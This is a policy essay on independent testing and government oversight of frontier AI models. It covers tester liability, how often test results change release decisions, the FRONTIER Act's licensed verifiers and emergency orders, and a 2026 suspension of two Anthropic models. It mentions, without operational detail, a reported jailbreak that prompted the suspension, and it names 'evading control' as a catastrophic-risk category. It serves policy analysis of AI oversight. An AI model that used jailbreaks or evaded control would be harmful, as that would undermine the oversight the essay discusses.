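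A similar distinction would work for AI. Testers should be fully liable if they invent results, claim to have run tests they didn't run or hide a conflict of interest. For careless work, the law could require insurance and cap damages at a multiple of the fee. Testers who followed a sound method, kept their logs and disclosed the gaps in their access should owe no damages for problems they honestly missed. Courts can't easily tell carelessness from bad luck until there are written standards for competent work, so accreditation and liability would have to develop together.

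The developer should remain fully liable whatever the tester concludes. It built the model, earns the revenue and usually knows things that the tester doesn't. If an approval shifted liability to a small testing firm, developers would have a strong reason to buy approvals from firms with little money, and those firms might be unable to compensate victims.

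## Do test results change decisions?

An honest, licensed tester can still write an accurate report that nobody acts on. If the tester finds that a model helps novices make a chemical weapon but the developer still releases it as planned, the test has protected nobody. Pull-through is the extent to which test results change decisions, such as whether to release, restrict or repair a model.

People who work on testing have long suspected that results seldom change decisions. *Under the radar?* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society, held between January and April 2024. The interviewees said that evaluations might not always lead to meaningful changes in companies' practices or release decisions. The institute concluded that only regulation could give companies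 enough reason to take results seriously, and it wanted regulators to be able to block models that appear unsafe. But it also thought that the tests of the time were better suited to exploring risks than to deciding which models could go on sale. Sixteen interviews can't show how often companies ignored bad results. The law has changed since then, but the institute's complaint still applies wherever testers can only advise.

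### Five steps from a test to a decision

A dangerous flaw changes a decision only if five steps all succeed. The percentages in this table are invented, and each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test finds the problem | 80% | 80% | More effort at elicitation; deeper access |
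| Somebody reports the finding | 90% | 72% | A duty to report; testers who are free to publish |
| The report arrives in time | 70% | 50% | Tests before internal use as well as before release |
| It reaches someone with authority | 50% | 25% | Reports that go straight to the board and a regulator |
| That person acts | 60% | 15% | Thresholds fixed in advance; legal powers and duties |

Each step in this example has at least even odds of success, but the chance that such a flaw changes a decision is only about 15% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6). A perfect test would raise that to just 19%, while getting every timely report to someone with authority would raise it to 30%. Most research on testing concerns the first step, but a developer that already tests fairly well may gain more from changing who reads the results.

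How early a test report is needed depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets its staff use it from April and sells it from July. A test in June can still affect the release, but it comes two months too late to prevent harm inside the company. UK AISI published its network test of GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had released the model, though OpenAI may have seen the results earlier.

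Thresholds set before testing help mainly with the last step, acting on the result. By the time a result arrives, the company may have announced a launch date and promised the model to customers, and its executives can easily persuade themselves that a ten-point gain for novices isn't much. If they have already written that a gain of that size would delay release, they have to break that promise or explain why it no longer makes sense. The threshold should specify what the company will do and who must do it, since "we will take appropriate measures" doesn't commit anyone to a particular action. It also helps if the company can't quietly change the threshold later.

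Outsiders can't easily measure how often test results change decisions. A test may work perfectly, find nothing wrong and give the company no reason to change its launch date, so only findings that call for a change should count. Even then, a company that delays a model after a bad result may have already planned the delay. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty if they kept a short, dated record of each major decision, including what they planned before the test, what the test found, what they did and why. An outside tester could then check a full year of records.

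### Six routes to a decision

Test results can affect a model by several routes, which differ mostly in speed and in who has to act.

| Route | Who acts | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | The developer's executives | Before release, or before internal use | The company interprets its own rules and can change them |
| Publication | Customers, investors, journalists | Days to years after publication | Nobody has to do anything |
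| Government order | An official with legal power | Hours to weeks | The official may be wrong or have other motives |
| Procurement | A large buyer | At the next contract | Other customers can still buy the model |
| Insurance | The insurer | When the policy comes up for renewal | No claims data for catastrophes |
| Lawsuit | A court | Usually years after the harm | Too late for the first victims |

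The safety framework is the only one of these routes that routinely takes effect before a model leaves the company, so it is valuable even though the company controls it. Publishing test results can add pressure. Car makers strengthened their cars after bad crash ratings, but buyers could see how the ratings affected their own safety. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails gains little by switching away from a model that might help a poisoner, and may not switch even after reading a damning report. Volkswagen also resisted published measurements until regulators threatened to block its next car models.

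Large buyers can demand test results before they sign a contract, but they also use their buying power for other purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could limit federal agencies' use of its models. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that the two had disagreed over Anthropic's insistence on safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about how the military could use its models, not about a failed test.

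When harms are common enough to produce regular claims, insurers can learn which test results predict losses and charge careless developers more. In a lawsuit, lawyers can ask what the company knew from past tests. That gives a developer a reason to act on bad results it already has, but also a reason to avoid tests that might produce them.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's own progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects this speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

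METR had published its assessment of Anthropic's research five days earlier, but the dates don't establish that an outside test made the company act. METR worked largely from Anthropic's own data, and the company's staff could have reached the same view without it. Companies preparing to sell shares must also disclose important risks to investors, which may have affected the timing. METR's review could still have mattered, for example by making a denial embarrassing, but Anthropic hasn't published a record showing whether its position changed after it read the review.

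A threshold based on expectations suits this kind of risk, because a company that waits until AI has visibly doubled its pace of research will have less time to prepare for the next doubling. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a score. Two honest executives could look at the same figures and disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, and a less honest one could put off the forecast until after a launch. To its credit, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold when it could have argued for longer that it hadn't. But meeting a threshold only classifies the risk. An outsider would need to know what the company would otherwise have done to credit the threshold with any later change in its plans.

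### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had launched earlier that week. The order was made under export control powers, which officials normally use to keep goods such as advanced chips from other countries. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

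The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, the government described only one narrow method, and only verbally. The method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report that it thought had prompted the order, and said that the flaws in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

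If this account is right, the order rested on weak evidence. A jailbreak matters when it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and defenders ask models to find and fix software flaws every day. But the account comes from the company that lost sales because of the order, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. Anthropic also said that it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private testers before launch, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, though that wouldn't rule out a narrow one.

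Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls without ever explaining them. Perhaps Anthropic had fixed the weakness, officials had decided that it was minor, or the two sides had struck a bargain. The Pentagon dispute came before the order and may have contributed to it, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. The jailbreak report doesn't prove that the order was about safety, either.

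In this case the government acted within days, but outsiders can't tell whether it had a sound finding to act on. The usual worry about pull-through is the reverse, that sound findings don't lead to action. Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Nobody could test that argument, because the government had published no standard. Other developers also learned little from the order about what to avoid, since none of them knew what Anthropic had done wrong.

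### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill, which grew out of the safety part of their Great American AI Act, covers nearly every step from a test to a government order. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places more duties on larger companies.

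| Company | Size over the past 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed IVO |

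A company reaches a tier only if it meets both conditions. A company that had spent $40 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, although its models might be as dangerous as those of a company that did. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the law might not cover it.

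An IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, both for models it sells and for those it uses internally. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a material chance that the model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

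Unlike most proposals, the bill puts its standard in writing, but it doesn't limit how much risk the public should bear. A model that might produce a dozen new medicines could pass despite a risk that many people would refuse. The bill leaves the decision about how much risk is acceptable mostly to the IVO and the officials who license it.

### Licences and immunity

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff, how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem, and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. But developers would still choose their IVOs, and the bill leaves most rules on fees and conflicts of interest to later regulations. The Under Secretary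 could order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, if it failed to follow the plan in an important way, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. The last rule would punish lenient testers but also reward testers for recommending every fix they can think of.

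The bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. This protection would let a small nonprofit do the work, but it goes further than necessary. If an IVO invented its test results and a cyberattack then destroyed $2 billion in property without hurting anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misreporting but sets no fine for it, so the main deterrent would have to be the threat of losing their licence.

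### One finding, day by day

In this example, a very large developer sells a model with a filter meant to block dangerous chemistry questions, and its IVO finds that the filter often fails in Portuguese. The events in this table are invented, but the deadlines come from the bill.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It recommends blocking all chemistry questions in Portuguese until the filter works. |
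| 14 | The developer's deadline for telling the IVO what it will do. It promises a better filter in three months and leaves the model as it is. |
| 21 | The IVO's deadline, seven days later, for judging that plan. It calls the plan inadequate. |
| 30 | The developer's deadline for sending the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and for publishing a redacted copy of the report. |
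| 40 | A new test shows that novices can use the gap to plan an attack that could kill hundreds. The IVO decides that the risk is imminent. |
| 43 | The IVO's deadline, 72 hours later, for referring the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a provisional order that stops the model from answering chemistry questions in Portuguese. |
| 47 | The IVO's deadline for a supplementary report to the developer and the Under Secretary. |
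| 54 | The developer's last day to ask for a hearing. It does so. |
| 84 | The Secretary's deadline for deciding the case after the hearing. |
| 86 | The Secretary issues a final order, three days before the provisional one would lapse. |
| 176 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has made a new finding and renewed it. |

The bill handles the early steps well. The developer can't edit the report before the government sees it, and officials can ask for the unredacted evidence. Illinois's law gives no state body an explicit right to do that. If the bill's rules guaranteed that somebody reported each finding and that it reached someone with authority, the total in the invented five-step example would rise from 15% to about 34%.

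The weak period is between day 0 and day 40. The government knows that the filter fails, and by day 30 it also knows that the IVO considers the developer's plan inadequate, but it can't order a repair unless the risk is imminent. The developer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for withholding access, missing a deadline or breaking its own safety framework, but not simply for having a bad filter. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for closing such gaps early. One possibility would be a deadline for the repair, with fines that grow until the IVO confirms that the repair works.

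Officials might avoid this problem by reading the bill broadly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a material chance of disaster. The Secretary could then act on day 0, because that chance already exists even if no attack is near. A developer would argue that "imminent" must add a further requirement. Congress should clarify the definition before an official has to interpret it in an emergency.

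The Secretary could also do nothing on day 44, and the model would stay in use even though the IVO had warned everyone it had to warn. The bill sets a deadline for the IVO's referral but not for the Secretary's answer, and it doesn't require the Secretary to explain in writing a decision not to act.

When the Secretary does act, the bill gives developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. An order must describe the danger and state what would end it. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days, and normally has to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final one 90 days unless renewed. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but before that it can bring only constitutional claims. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might not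 learn for weeks why a model had changed or disappeared.

One clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause might not have stopped the June order, because the government cited national security without naming a particular danger and could have argued that it was acting on other grounds. Officials would then have more freedom the less they explained, so courts would need to examine an order's real purpose.

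### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act isn't law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Whitford (2026) reports in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* that in September Trahan urged the committee to take up the bill as an alternative to federal oversight that she called "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

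The two sponsors may now split over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised the June draft for overriding too many state laws and wanted somewhat stronger federal powers. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, says Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, which is close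 to the risk behind Anthropic's threshold.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed will expire when the new members take office in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can veto what they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for frontier safety rules in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

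### Should the government be able to block a release?

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether test results should let the government stop a model's release. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares their proposals with the Great American AI Act, which would have let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter a release if outside testers found the model's risks unacceptable. OpenAI's plan would have given the government only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors. The federal testing centre would have set the audit method but not the safety outcome. Fathom calls OpenAI's plan the weakest, but as a sponsor of California's SB 813, Fathom has a stake in the licensed testers that the plan left out.

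The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the power he wanted to the FAA's power over aircraft. Anthropic's framework would also have evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions. The company's objections to the June order are consistent with this position, because it had asked for a decision based on testing and a stated standard, and it says the order came with neither.

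A serious argument against a veto is that even good tests can block more safe models than dangerous ones if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 are too dangerous to release, and a test flags 90% of those but also 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 4 or 5 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the vetoes will be mistakes. Each mistake does harm, such as delaying a medicine or keeping defenders from finding a software flaw. Officials may give these harms too little weight because the public will rarely notice them, whereas it will blame officials for a disaster they allowed.

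A veto also gives politicians power over companies they dislike. An administration in a contract dispute with a developer could find a safety reason to stop its newest model, and even a groundless order could cost the developer a month of sales. The veto wouldn't reach foreign developers in the same way, so customers might switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards. A developer that expects a ban after a bad result also has less reason to test thoroughly or talk openly with testers. UK AISI gets early access to models partly because companies don't fear that it will stop them.

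An advisory system avoids these problems but leaves the decision to act on test results to the company that loses money by acting. That may be good enough for a flaw the developer can fix in a day. It is much less adequate when the right decision is to give up a year's revenue or let a rival release first.

Lawmakers could address some of the objections by adjusting the power rather than rejecting it. Officials could order a second test before a long suspension, which would catch many false alarms if the second team worked independently. They could restrict one dangerous use and leave the model available for others, as in the Portuguese example. The law could also encourage developers to stay open with testers by treating a company that reports its own bad result more leniently than one that hides it.

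The hardest objection to a government veto over AI models is that officials could abuse it for political ends, and the June order strengthens that objection. But the order also shows that officials can block models without a formal veto. The government used an export law to take two models off the market, without a published test or public explanation. California's proposed shutdown power could add a second authority with its own rules. A narrow federal power with short time limits and early access to a judge would probably be safer than the powers officials already use. Officials should have to give written reasons within days whenever they block a model or decline to act on a tester's warning.
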